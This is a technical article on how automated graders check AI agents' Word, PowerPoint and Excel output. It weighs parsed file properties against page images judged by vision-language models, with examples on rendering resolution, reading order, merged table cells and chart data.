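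Cells with no fill can mislead a grader too. In another thread, *Accurately identify fill color*, a user read the fill of an untouched white cell and got 00000000, which looks like the code for black. openpyxl uses that value by default, so the grader should first check whether the cell has a fill.

The gaps are wider in PowerPoint. Lv and colleagues report that python-pptx has limited support for transitions, animation effects and SmartArt, Office's tool for ready-made diagrams. OfficeEval has 555 criteria for animations and transitions. The file still stores these features, so a grader can read the raw XML or use a fuller library, though the checks take more work to write.

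Querying Office itself fills other gaps, but the results may not match the saved file. In some WordEval cases, Word's object model listed the picture effect the task required, but the file lacked the image layer Word normally saves with that effect. Park and colleagues therefore also check the saved package for some commands. Their grader needs Windows and Word, so it is harder to run at scale than a script that only parses the file.

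## The case for judging page images

A property check finds only the defects its author thought to test for. Suppose the agent adds a sentence to the Option B column of a slide in options.pptx, and the column's last line now runs over a source note at the bottom. The wording is right and the text box still has its stored width and position, so neither the extracted text nor a check of those properties would reveal the problem. A person who opens the slide sees it at once, and a grader with an image of the slide can see it too, even if nobody wrote a rule about source notes.

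A vision-language model can also judge whether a slide meets a request such as "make the slide look professional", which depends on how fonts, margins and spacing work together. It can grade all three formats the same way because it receives Word pages, slides and printed sheets as images. The images omit a workbook's formulas, but most recipients never look at them.

Appearance affects how people judge finished work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI agents' files with those of human experts in the same occupation, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained black squares. A renderer typically draws such a mark when the font has no shape for a character, so the extracted text could contain an ordinary hyphen where the reader sees a square.

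### From file to image

On a Linux machine, two commands turn the memo into pictures:

```
soffice --headless --convert-to pdf memo.docx
pdftoppm -r 150 -png memo.pdf memo
```

LibreOffice, run without opening a window, lays out the memo and writes a PDF, which fixes the position of every letter. A utility called pdftoppm then turns each PDF page into a PNG image, here at 150 dots per inch (dpi). The grading program sends the images to a vision-language model with the task and one or more criteria. Singh and colleagues give their agents the same two tools for inspecting documents.

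Errors can enter at each step. If LibreOffice breaks a line in the wrong place, the PDF keeps the mistake, and a higher-resolution image won't fix it. If the PNG's resolution is too low, small print that was sharp in the PDF becomes unreadable. The model can also misread an image that a person would read easily.

### Resolution

An A4 page measures 8.27 by 11.69 inches, so at 150 dpi its image is about 1,240 by 1,754 pixels. Type sizes are in points, and there are 72 points to the inch. The height of *p*-point type at *d* dpi is therefore

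height in pixels = *p* × *d* / 72.

If the memo's footnote is in 8-point type, the type is about 17 pixels high, including room for the highest and lowest parts of letters. A digit is roughly seven-tenths of that height, or 12 pixels, which is usually enough to tell a 3 from an 8.

However, many services shrink large images before the model receives them. If the limit is 1,000 pixels on the long side, the footnote's type shrinks to about 9.5 pixels and its digits to less than 7. Rendering at 300 dpi doesn't help, because the service shrinks the bigger image to the same 1,000 pixels. Cutting the page in two keeps the text larger, because each half can use the full 1,000 pixels.

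| Image | Size in pixels | Height of 8-point type |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page at 150 dpi | 1,240 × 1,754 | 16.7 |
| Whole page, long side reduced to 1,000 | 707 × 1,000 | 9.5 |
| Half a page, long side reduced to 1,000 | 1,000 × 707 | 13.4 |
| Whole page at 72 dpi | 595 × 842 | 8.0 |

A model given only half a page can't judge the balance of the whole page. A careful grader would send the full page to judge design and enlarged sections to check small print, though this takes more images.

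Long documents make the problem worse. For GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis renders pages at 150 dpi, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It goes as low as 72 dpi when a model or its provider can't accept that much data, and sometimes combines several pages into one image. The models also receive the full extracted text, so they don't have to read 8-pixel type. A grader given only images of an eighty-page report wouldn't have that text to fall back on.

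### DocReward

In *DocReward*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that receives only rendered pages. It returns one score for a document's structure and style, including margins, white space, alignment, fonts and consistent headings.

The training data had to separate layout from writing, or the model might have learned to reward good prose. The researchers therefore built pairs of documents with identical text and different layouts. They collected Word files from government archives and the web, and kept those that GPT-5 rated above 8 out of 10 for structure and style. They then extracted the text and had language models rebuild each document with python-docx. A model compared some of the rebuilt versions with the originals and improved them. This process produced 117,108 pairs from 69,137 documents, with an average length of 3.2 pages.

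Most of these pairs were labelled by a rule or a model, not by people judging each pair. The researchers marked the human original as better in every pair that included it, after an inspection of 100 samples supported this rule. If models had made both versions, another model picked the better one, using the original as a reference. Its choices matched those of human experts on 92.5 per cent of 120 pairs.

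DocReward learns from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability. If documents A and B have scores *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, then

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Training adjusts the scores to raise this probability for the document with the better label. *DocReward*, Microsoft Research Asia's summary of the project, shows three versions of a form. The first has uneven gaps and misaligned fields, and scores 1.21. The second is tidier, but its heading is too small and its fields lack borders, and it scores 2.11. The third has a larger heading and a well-aligned layout, and scores 5.34. The formula gives the second form a 71 per cent chance of being better than the first, and the third a 96 per cent chance of being better than the second.

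To test the model, annotators ranked documents with the same text, which gave 1,443 pairs. Their rankings were consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The table shows how often each model preferred the same document as the annotators did.

| Model | Scoring each document alone | Comparing two documents |
|---|---|---|
| DocReward, 7 billion parameters | 82.3% | – |
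| DocReward, 3 billion parameters | 80.6% | – |
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0% | 56.1% |

Liu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL, so their training made a large difference. Qwen2.5-VL's 46.0 per cent is below chance, possibly because it gave many pairs equal scores. The general models in the comparison are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be closer to DocReward.

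The 82.3 per cent may overstate how well DocReward can grade agents' work. Since the human original always won in training, DocReward could have learned to recognise python-docx output rather than poor layout, and an agent's grader will mostly be given documents of that kind. Microsoft Research Asia reports a smaller test, on 473 pairs, in which DocReward's accuracy was 89.2 per cent overall but 78.2 per cent when models had made both documents. It was still well ahead of GPT-5, whose accuracy on those pairs was 64.9 per cent.

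Its scores also led to better documents. An agent produced several versions of the same text, and DocReward, GPT-5 and a random draw each picked one. Human judges preferred DocReward's pick in 60.8 per cent of comparisons with the other two, and preferred the alternative in 16.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues then used DocReward as a reward in reinforcement learning and compared it with a simple rule-based reward that penalised failures such as invalid code. Among six versions of two agents, Qwen2.5-Coder's average rank improved from 4.06 with the rule to 2.84 with DocReward, and GPT-4o's improved from 2.70 to 2.02. Qwen2.5-Coder's match with the source text stayed at about 98 per cent, so its gain in appearance did not come from dropping content.

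DocReward ignores the quality of the text by design. If two copies of the budget memo have the same layout but one gives the wrong total, it isn't built to score the correct one higher. It also gives one score for a whole document, which doesn't show whether the memo meets a particular criterion. It is suited only to measuring presentation, alongside a separate check of content.

### GDPval's automated grader

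Experts took more than an hour on average to compare two GDPval submissions, so Patwardhan and colleagues also built an experimental automated grader based on GPT-5. It runs in a container that has LibreOffice and tools for converting PDFs to images, as well as python-docx, python-pptx and openpyxl. Because the grader can render a file or read its contents directly, its results don't isolate the value of page images.

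The grader compares an agent's file with a human expert's. A preference for the agent's file counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. If *H* is a human judge's verdict and *A* is the automated grader's, their agreement is

agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|.

Average agreement was 65.7 per cent between the grader and the experts, and 70.8 per cent between two experts. The gap is small, but neither number is high. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 per cent, because a tie is half a point from either preference. The experts' disagreement also limits how high any grader could score.

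Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the automated grader often failed on them or was likely to be unreliable. Some of those tasks need internet access, some need software other than Python, and some depend on sound. Missing fonts also make some files look different in the container than on the expert's computer. The grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which may be because it tends to favour output like its own.

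An experiment with GPT-5 as the agent gives some evidence of what images can reveal. The agent received a new prompt with instructions to convert its files to PNGs and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. The share of runs in which it inspected its files visually rose from 15 to 97 per cent, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and its win rate against human experts rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also included advice on fonts and special characters, so the images may not explain all of the improvement.

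The 64 per cent figure is a reason for caution about using models as graders. Nearly every agent looked at its work, yet serious errors remained in most decks. GPT-5 either missed these errors or noticed them and couldn't fix them. It would be a poor grader only if it missed them, and the experiment doesn't show which happened.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark on the same 220 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, blind comparisons between agents' submissions determine each agent's Elo rating, a measure that chess organisations use to rank players. A panel of models makes the comparisons. On the usual Elo scale,

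P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the ratings. An agent with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale.

Comparisons suit matters of taste, because a judge can often say which of two decks looks better without being able to define a good deck. But a rating based on comparisons can't show whether a file meets a criterion, because one submission would still win even if both had text running off the slide. The overall rating also doesn't give a false-pass rate or show how much the files' appearance contributed to the result.

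Another Artificial Analysis benchmark, AA-Briefcase, scores presentation separately. Judges compare two submissions once for the quality of the analysis and once for how professional they look, and they mark factual requirements against a rubric. The company tells the rubric judge that it may receive text, images, or notes about content the parser doesn't support. The judge must fail any criterion for which the submission provides no evidence, so it wrongly fails a criterion if the only evidence is a chart that doesn't reach it in any form.

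### How well models read slides

A clear picture is only useful if the model can read it. Kang, Bao and Goswami (2025) tested five vision-language models on 1,948 slides from 100 public decks in *VLM-SlideEval*. To establish what was on each slide, they first parsed its XML, then got the actual font sizes and text boundaries from PowerPoint after it had laid out the text. Each model received only a picture of the slide and had to list every element with its position, text and formatting.

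The researchers then had to decide which reported element corresponded to which real one. For each possible pair, they calculated a cost:

cost = *α*(1 − overlap) + *β*(distance) + *γ*(size difference) + *δ*(1 − text similarity).

Overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Distance is measured between their centres, and the Greek letters are weights. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. Suppose a model reports two boxes for the columns on options.pptx, with these costs:

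| | Reported box 1 | Reported box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Option B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Matching the closest pair first would join Option A to box 1 and leave Option B with box 2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm joins Option A to box 2 and Option B to box 1, for a total of 0.4. Any pair still further apart than a set limit doesn't count as a match, so the real element counts as missed and the reported one as invented.

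| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements matched (F1) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Text content (F1) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Average overlap of matched boxes | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Font correctly named | 17% | 33% | 32% | 42% |
| Average error in font size | 5.9 pt | 10.2 pt | 6.2 pt | 9.0 pt |

F1 is 1 when a model reports every element and invents none. Two identical boxes have an overlap of 0.45 when one is shifted sideways by 38 per cent of its width. Estimates this rough can't establish whether a line crosses the edge of its box by a few pixels. The model's font-size estimates, with an average error of 6 points, are also nearly useless for checking whether text is at least 20 points, while the object model gives the exact size. o3 estimated text colour more accurately, with a small average error that a careful viewer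 could still see.

Listing coordinates is harder than noticing that something looks wrong, so a model could do badly on this test and still be a useful judge. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second test that is closer to grading. They damaged the layout, text or style of each of 234 slides at eleven levels of severity, from none to extreme. Layout damage moved and resized elements, text damage added typing errors and stray boxes, and style damage changed fonts and colours. The models then rated the slides on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 100.

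For layout and style, ratings on the 100-point scale were less consistent than on the five-point scale and tracked the damage no better. On the five-point scale, the layout rating stayed the same or got worse in 87 to 95 per cent of steps to a higher level of damage. On the 100-point scale, this happened in only 62 to 73 per cent of steps; in the rest, the more damaged slide got a better rating. The five-point scale has an advantage on this measure because equal ratings count as consistent, so a judge that gave every slide a 3 would be perfectly consistent without detecting any damage.

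The finer scale helped for text, raising the rank correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the amount of damage from 0.51 to 0.75, where 1 means the ratings rank the levels of damage perfectly. Models also disagreed most about text. Even the two most similar models had a correlation of only about 0.55, while many pairs exceeded 0.8 for layout and style. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change text scores considerably.

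Even the lightest damage in this test was easy to see. At the first level above zero, the typical sideways shift was 5.6 per cent of the slide's width, or about 19 mm on a standard widescreen slide. A client may object to a column that is 3 mm out of line, but these results don't show whether a model would notice it.

The models did worst on whole decks. When they had to put shuffled slides back in order, the best one scored a Kendall's tau of 0.12, which means it ordered about 56 per cent of slide pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A grader may therefore judge each slide reasonably well and still be unable to tell whether a presentation builds a coherent argument.

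Current models may read slides much better than the table suggests, because these models are old and some abilities were already improving quickly. On slides with more than 32 elements, GPT-4.1 returned a usable list only 18 per cent of the time, while o3 and GPT-5 almost always did. In 2026, Singh and colleagues still describe models as prone to "geometric blindness", but the studies they cite for this are from 2024 and 2025.

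### Differences between renderers

A grader that reads a page image perfectly can still give the wrong verdict if the image differs from what the client sees. Substitute fonts are a common cause of such differences, but some do little harm. For example, the machine that runs GDPval's grader has Liberation Sans in place of Arial. Characters in the two fonts have the same widths, so lines break in the same places, although the letters look slightly different.

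Line spacing also matters, because a renderer calculates it partly from measurements stored in the font. An A4 page with 25 mm margins at the top and bottom has about 700 points of height for text. If each line takes 14 points in Word, 50 lines fit. If LibreOffice with a substitute font gives each line 14.3 points, only 48 fit, and a memo that fills one page in Word runs onto a second. The same 2 per cent difference would add four pages to an eighty-page report of continuous text.

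Text that fits its box in LibreOffice may overflow when the client opens the deck in PowerPoint. In reinforcement learning, the agent would learn to produce files that look right in the grader's renderer. If the grader uses LibreOffice and the clients use Microsoft Office, some of what the agent learns will be wrong for them.

Patwardhan and colleagues reduce font problems through the agent's prompt, which recommends the freely available Noto Sans and Noto Serif and tells the agent to embed any other font in the file. The grader's operator can also install the fonts that clients use. LibreOffice can still lay out pages differently from Word, so a strict page limit needs to be checked in the client's own application.

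### Wide sheets

For a workbook, the page image is often further from what the client sees. People usually read a workbook on screen, where they can scroll, but conversion to PDF divides it into pages. Singh and colleagues warn that page images can cut off parts of wide sheets.

Suppose the agent expands budget.xlsx to show each month, with one column for the labels, twelve for the months and one for the total. With Excel's default column width and margins, about ten columns fit across a portrait A4 page. The first page shows the labels and the months from January to September. The other four columns go on another page, where the amounts have no labels beside them. A grader that receives only the first page may wrongly fail the file for leaving out the total. A grader that receives both pages has to match the amounts to their labels by row position.

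The operator can set the renderer to fit the sheet to one page across, but this shrinks the text. Fourteen columns fit at about 74 per cent of full size, which reduces 11-point type to 8 points. Fifty columns fit at about 21 per cent, which reduces it to little more than 2 points, or about 5 pixels at 150 dpi. A larger paper size avoids splitting the sheet across pages, though the image may still be shrunk before it reaches the model. Separate images of each part of the sheet keep the text readable if every image repeats the row labels.

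Whether the split is a defect depends on the request. If the manager plans to print the budget, a total on a page by itself is a fault, and the page image is the best evidence of it. If she will only open the file in Excel, the split comes from the grader's conversion, and the agent should not lose points for it.

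## Does the grader need the layout? Slides, charts and tables

The position of text on a slide can carry meaning that the words alone don't. In options.pptx, a cost belongs to Option A because it is under that heading. As long as each column is a single text box, a converter keeps the heading and its cost together. But if an agent builds the slide from smaller boxes, a grader that reads extracted text depends on the converter's output order to match each cost to its option.

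### Reading order

Suppose the agent gives each heading, cost and date its own box. It then finds a mistake in Option A's cost, deletes that box and adds a new one. PowerPoint files list shapes from back to front, and a new shape goes on top, so the new box is last in the file. The agent has also placed Option B's cost a millimetre higher than Option A's, a difference nobody would notice.

| Text | Place in the file | Distance from left | Distance from top |
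|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Ready in March | 2 | 2.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| Option B | 3 | 18.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 250,000 | 4 | 18.0 cm | 5.9 cm |
| Ready in June | 5 | 18.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 400,000 | 6 | 2.0 cm | 6.0 cm |

The same six boxes then give three different readings:

```
File order:        Option A / Ready in March / Option B / 250,000 / Ready in June / 400,000
Coordinate order:  Option A / Option B / 250,000 / 400,000 / Ready in March / Ready in June
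A person:          Option A / 400,000 / Ready in March
                   Option B / 250,000 / Ready in June
```

In file order, Option A seems to have no cost and Option B seems to have two. Coordinate order sorts the boxes from top to bottom and then from left to right, so the one-millimetre difference puts Option B's cost first. A grader that matches the first heading to the first cost will assign 250,000 to Option A and fail a correct slide. If the agent had put the costs under the wrong headings, the same sorting would swap them back, and the grader would pass a slide that misleads the manager.

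A converter can avoid this error by treating boxes within a few millimetres of each other as one row. But it would still read across the slide, which mixes the two options if each has several lines of argument. Reading down each column fixes that, but on a slide with labels on the left and explanations on the right, it separates every label from its explanation, so no single rule suits both slides.

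The object model avoids the problem of order because a program can compare positions directly. This function checks whether two boxes are side by side:

```python
def side_by_side(a, b):
    apart = a.left + a.width <= b.left or b.left + b.width <= a.left
    shared = min(a.top + a.height, b.top + b.height) - max(a.top, b.top)
    return apart and shared >= 0.5 * min(a.height, b.height)
```

The check requires a horizontal gap between the boxes (or at least no overlap) and a shared vertical range of at least half the shorter box's height. The one-half threshold is a judgement call. Boxes inside a group need extra code because their coordinates are relative to the group. Someone also has to tell the program which boxes make up each option, which is easy for a known template but hard for a slide that an agent designed from scratch. A vision-language model can see the two columns in a page image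 without any of this preparation.

### Text that overflows its box

Suppose Option A's date changes to "Ready in September, subject to approval". The label is in 14-point type, and its box is 6 cm wide and 0.9 cm high. The extracted text contains every word, and the object model gives the type size and the box's dimensions. When PowerPoint displays the slide, the label wraps onto a second line that hangs below the box. The file doesn't record the wrap or the overflow, but the page image shows both.

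A program can estimate from the stored sizes whether a label fits. If it has *n* characters with an average width of *w*, and the box has an inner width of *W*, then

lines ≈ *nw* / *W*, rounded up.

Letters in a typical font are about half as wide as the type size, so *w* is 7 points here. The box is 170 points wide, and PowerPoint's default margins leave about 156 for text. The label's 39 characters need 273 points, so they take two lines. With normal line spacing and margins, two lines need about 41 points of height, but the box is only 25.5 points high. The text overflows by about 5 mm, which is enough to detect with a rough estimate.

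The estimate is much less useful when the text is almost as wide as the space for it. "Ready in mid-September" has 22 characters, which need an estimated 154 points and fit on one line with 2 points to spare. If the font's letters average 0.52 of the type size instead of 0.5, they need 160 points and the label wraps. *From Dead Pixels to Editable Slides* (2026), which describes a system that rebuilds pictures of infographics as Google Slides, lists this among the system's recurring failures. When the font's measurements didn't match the original's, the rebuilt text had the right words but the wrong line breaks and box sizes.

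A renderer can settle these cases without giving the grader a picture. PowerPoint can report the boundaries of text after laying it out, as it did when Kang and colleagues tested how well models read slides, and a program can then compare those boundaries with the box.

*ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to help agents make slides from documents. After each edit, the system renders the slide and sends the agent a short text report. The report names any elements that overflow, overlap or run off the slide, and gives the positions and sizes of the main elements. The researchers left out screenshots, which often caused the agent to hallucinate. The system does use images later, when a model reviews the whole deck for design and content.

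ReDeck also refuses a revised deck if it has more layout faults than the version the agent started with. If *V*<sub>0</sub> is the number of faults at the start and *V* is the number now, the agent may submit only when

*V* − *V*<sub>0</sub> ≤ 0.

This rule suits an editor that has to make progress, but a grader would need the total count, since a deck that began with three overflowing labels could pass with three still overflowing. The grader also has to measure the text itself, because a box's bounds alone don't show whether its text has spilled out. ReDeck takes its measurements of HTML slides from a web browser. For PowerPoint files, Tian and colleagues give the shapes' bounds as an example of the geometry.

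Measurement can produce false fails too. Text that hangs 2 mm out of a box looks normal to the manager if the box has no border or fill and nothing is below it, but with a source note there, the same overhang may make both lines hard to read. *SlideAudit* (2025), a dataset and taxonomy of slide faults, has separate categories for content that overflows or is cut off and for text that overlaps an image. A measuring program can check for both but needs a rule for when each one matters.

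### Converting reports to markdown

*Meet Your New Client* (Simmering, Tabino and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information slide decks lose when converted to markdown. The researchers collected 41 PowerPoint files, including market research reports, conference presentations and lecture slides, and also saved each one as a PDF from PowerPoint. The decks averaged 38 slides. Two of the researchers wrote 468 factual questions, each answerable from a single element on a single slide.

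Four converters then turned the files into markdown, and a vision-language model wrote captions for pictures where the converter supported this. Unlike the other three, Zerox OCR gives a vision-language model an image of each page and has the model write the markdown. A language model answered each question from the document's full markdown, and another model compared its answer with the researchers' own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several combinations of captioning and answering models.

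| Converter | Source file | Text | Table | Diagram | Native chart | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docling | PowerPoint | 94.4 | 94.5 | 60.6 | 16.7 | 9.7 |
| Marker | PowerPoint | 93.4 | 94.2 | 54.0 | 18.2 | 57.7 |
| MarkItDown | PowerPoint | 94.0 | 91.9 | 59.9 | 70.1 | 59.0 |
| Docling | PDF | 92.9 | 90.4 | 74.3 | 57.1 | 72.5 |
| Marker | PDF | 95.8 | 91.2 | 73.5 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| MarkItDown | PDF | 94.4 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 32.7 | 8.4 |
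| Zerox OCR | PDF | 96.1 | 94.2 | 88.5 | 60.0 | 58.1 |

(The paper's text attributes MarkItDown's 80.2 per cent on diagrams to PowerPoint files, but its table of results attributes it to PDFs.)

Conversion preserved plain text and tables well. The one weak result for tables, 77.0 per cent, came from PDFs converted with MarkItDown, which writes their table cells as loose snippets. A grader that converts the original deck avoids this problem.

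Diagrams lost much more. A converter can extract the words in a flow chart's boxes but leave out the arrows between them. A grader checking that rejected invoices go back to the supplier then has both boxes but can't tell which way the process runs. Zerox OCR did best on diagrams, probably because its model redraws boxes and arrows with text characters.

The results for pictures depended mostly on whether the converter captioned them. Docling doesn't caption pictures in PowerPoint files, and models using its output answered 9.7 per cent of the picture questions correctly, though those answers may have appeared elsewhere in the deck. Captioning with GPT-4.1 Mini instead of Qwen2.5-32B raised overall accuracy by 5 to 8 points, depending on which model answered the questions. Current models would probably write even better captions, but only if the converter sends them the pictures.

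Some files didn't convert at all. MarkItDown had trouble with 17 decks that contained shapes with no recorded position or size, and Marker failed on 15 documents because of an old Windows image format. Simmering and colleagues excluded these files from their results, so MarkItDown's figures for PowerPoint come from no more than 24 of the 41 decks. A grader can't exclude a submission so easily. If it gives a zero whenever the converter crashes, it wrongly marks every criterion the file meets as failed.

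The study supports the claim that ordinary converters drop charts and diagrams, at least in their mid-2025 versions. It is weaker evidence for using page images, because the model that answered the questions was never given one. The closest condition was Zerox OCR, which used page images to write the markdown, and the model still got 40 per cent of the chart questions wrong.

### Chart data and chart pictures

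A native PowerPoint chart stores its numbers. For each series, the file holds a name, the category labels and the values, and it usually includes a small workbook with the source data. If the agent adds a chart of the two options' costs, python-pptx can read it directly:

```python
plot = shape.chart.plots[0]
labels = list(plot.categories)        # ['Option A', 'Option B']
values = list(plot.series[0].values)  # [400000.0, 250000.0]
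```

With these values, a grader can check whether the chart matches the budget to the last digit. A grader who has only a picture of the chart must estimate the values unless the bars have printed labels. If the vertical axis runs from 0 to 500,000 over 300 pixels, misreading the top of a bar by 3 pixels puts the estimate off by 5,000. The grader can easily tell 400,000 from 250,000 but would not notice a bar drawn at 403,000 instead of 400,000.

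The results from Simmering and colleagues fit this account. MarkItDown extracts chart data from PowerPoint files, and models answered 70.1 per cent of the chart questions correctly from its output. The best result from PDFs, where a chart is only a drawing, was 60.0 per cent. Docling and Marker gave the models much less information from the PowerPoint files, and accuracy fell below 20 per cent. A grader can therefore do worse with extracted text than with a picture, even when the file contains the exact numbers.

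MarkItDown's score was still far from perfect, possibly because some of the decks used text boxes outside the chart object as axis labels. The markdown could then contain both the chart's values and their labels without showing that they belonged together.

Exact values also don't show how a chart looks. If the axis starts at 200,000, Option A's bar is four times as tall as Option B's, although Option A costs only 1.6 times as much. A program can read that starting point from the file if the agent set it, but if the agent left the axis on automatic, the renderer chooses the range and a parsing library can't report it. A grader also needs the page image, or a renderer's measurements, to find a legend that covers a bar.

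### Merged cells, header levels and colour

Word and PowerPoint tables often have headings that span several columns. Suppose the memo breaks the two options down by year, in thousands. "Option A" spans the columns for 2027 and 2028, and "Option B" spans another pair. Option A's training budget of 30 covers both years, so the agent has merged its cells for those years. Two amounts have an amber background, with a note that they await approval. Option A's total is 400.

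Ordinary markdown allows one header row and has no notation for merged cells. A converter might write this:

```
|          | Option A |      | Option B |      |
|----------|----------|------|----------|------|
|          | 2027     | 2028 | 2027     | 2028 |
| Licences | 200      | 50   | 60       | 40   |
| Staff    | 80       | 40   | 70       | 50   |
| Training | 30       |      | 20       | 10   |
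```

A grader that counts only the column labelled "Option A" gets a total of 310. A capable model will probably infer from the repeated years that the blank heading belongs to Option A too, but it can't infer that the training budget covers both years, because a merged cell and an empty one look the same in this format.

python-docx repeats a merged cell's text at every position it covers:

```
['',         'Option A', 'Option A', 'Option B', 'Option B']
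['',         '2027',     '2028',     '2027',     '2028'    ]
['Licences', '200',      '50',       '60',       '40'      ]
['Staff',    '80',       '40',       '70',       '50'      ]
['Training', '30',       '30',       '20',       '10'      ]
```

Every column now has the right heading, but a program that adds up Option A's amounts counts the training budget twice and gets 430. It can avoid this by checking whether neighbouring positions refer to the same underlying cell.

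A vision-language model might describe the page image this way: "Each option has columns for 2027 and 2028. Staff costs 60 and 40 under Option A, and training costs 30 across both years. Two cells are amber." This description has the headings, the merged cell and the colour right, but gives 80 as 60.

| View | Option A's total (correct: 400) | Cause of the error | Training budget for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
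| Markdown | 310 | Blank heading above 2028 | 30 (wrong) |
| python-docx grid | 430 | Merged cell counted twice | 30 (wrong) |
| Description of the image | 380 | Misread digit | Not stated (correct) |

The markdown also leaves out colour, so it contains the note about amber cells but doesn't show which cells are amber. The Word file stores the fill, but python-docx has no simple property for it, so the program has to read the XML. The image shows the colour directly.

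Many tables in Excel worksheets are just filled cells that nobody has marked as a table. Systems tested by Shaik and colleagues scored 48 to 58 per cent on questions about such ranges, compared with 78 to 86 per cent for formal tables.

Some text formats can keep merged cells. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, compared formats by the table features they can express. CSV and ordinary markdown can't represent merged cells or nested headers, while HTML and LaTeX can represent both but use many more tokens. The researchers therefore propose an extension of markdown in which `<<` means that a cell continues the one to its left, and every row above the dividing line is a header:

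```
|          | Option A | <<   | Option B | <<   |
|          | 2027     | 2028 | 2027     | 2028 |
|----------|----------|------|----------|------|
| Licences | 200      | 50   | 60       | 40   |
| Staff    | 80       | 40   | 70       | 50   |
| Training | 30       | <<   | 20       | 10   |
```

Both errors in the markdown version disappear. Kim and colleagues report that, across five models, this format gave about the same accuracy as HTML, with a better balance between accuracy and tokens. Their main test set has 1,089 synthetic tables. They kept a question only if two small models gave the same answer as the model that wrote it, so the set may lack the hardest questions. The extension has no notation for colour.

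### Tables given to models as text and as images

Experiments on this question go back at least to *Tables as Texts or Images*, a 2024 paper by Deng and colleagues. It found that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro did about as well with images of tables as with text, and sometimes better, according to *Texts or Images?* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2025). The survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) adds that colouring rows differently helped models read table images, though strong models gained little. The models tested are now several generations old, and later experiments have controlled the comparison more carefully.

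Zhou and colleagues built a set of 1,600 questions about tables, divided equally into four groups by table size and by whether the answer was in a cell or needed reasoning. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B did slightly better with text than with images in three of the four groups. They conclude that images work better than text for a large model, but they base this on comparing Qwen2-VL-72B reading images with a related text-only model reading text.

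| Questions | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tables, reasoning | 46.8% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| Large tables, retrieval | 78.9% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Small tables, reasoning | 60.7% | 67.1% | 70.0% |
| Small tables, retrieval | 88.1% | 87.7% | 89.4% |

Among six smaller models, text was clearly better for large tables. The threshold for "large" was 288 tokens of text and about two million pixels, and many worksheets are far bigger.

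*RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used harder material: 708 real tables from public data sites, with nested headers, sub-tables and sometimes cell colours that carry meaning. GPT-4o answered 60.3 per cent of the fact-checking questions correctly from text, 43.4 per cent from images and 62.5 per cent from both. But on questions about table structure, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 63.6 per cent with text alone to 56.7 per cent with both.

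As tables grew from under 10,000 tokens to over 20,000, GPT-4o's average score dropped from 56 to 31 with text and from 43 to 13 with images. The text in these tests was LaTeX, which preserves merged cells, so the results don't show how well GPT-4o would do with the flattened markdown that many graders receive.

*TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications, found a similar gap. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6 per cent with the tables as HTML and 77.2 per cent with them as images, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 81.0 to 53.8 per cent.

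Most of the gap has disappeared with newer models. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, Alonso and Lapata (2026) gave seven vision-language models financial documents with tables as either HTML or images made from that HTML, keeping the surrounding text the same. Documents in one set, MultiHiertt, typically have three tables, while those in the other, FinLongDocQA, typically have 80 tables over 100 pages.

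| Model | MultiHiertt, HTML | MultiHiertt, images | FinLongDocQA, HTML | FinLongDocQA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.5% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 44.2% | 44.9% | 44.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 39.6% | 40.5% | 29.0% | 25.8% |

These scores are for images at the highest resolution tested. When Alonso and Lapata shrank each table to 64 tokens, Gemma's accuracy on MultiHiertt fell from 44.9 to 24.7 per cent. Gemma also wrote more than twice as much reasoning while trying to make out the numbers, which cancelled the reduction in tokens from using smaller images. The models could still tell which tables were relevant, so the researchers let each model choose tables from the small images and then gave it those tables at full size. On the long documents, this used 41 per cent fewer tokens than showing every table at full size and raised accuracy by 5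 points. A grader could use the same method to find the one table in a long report that a criterion concerns.

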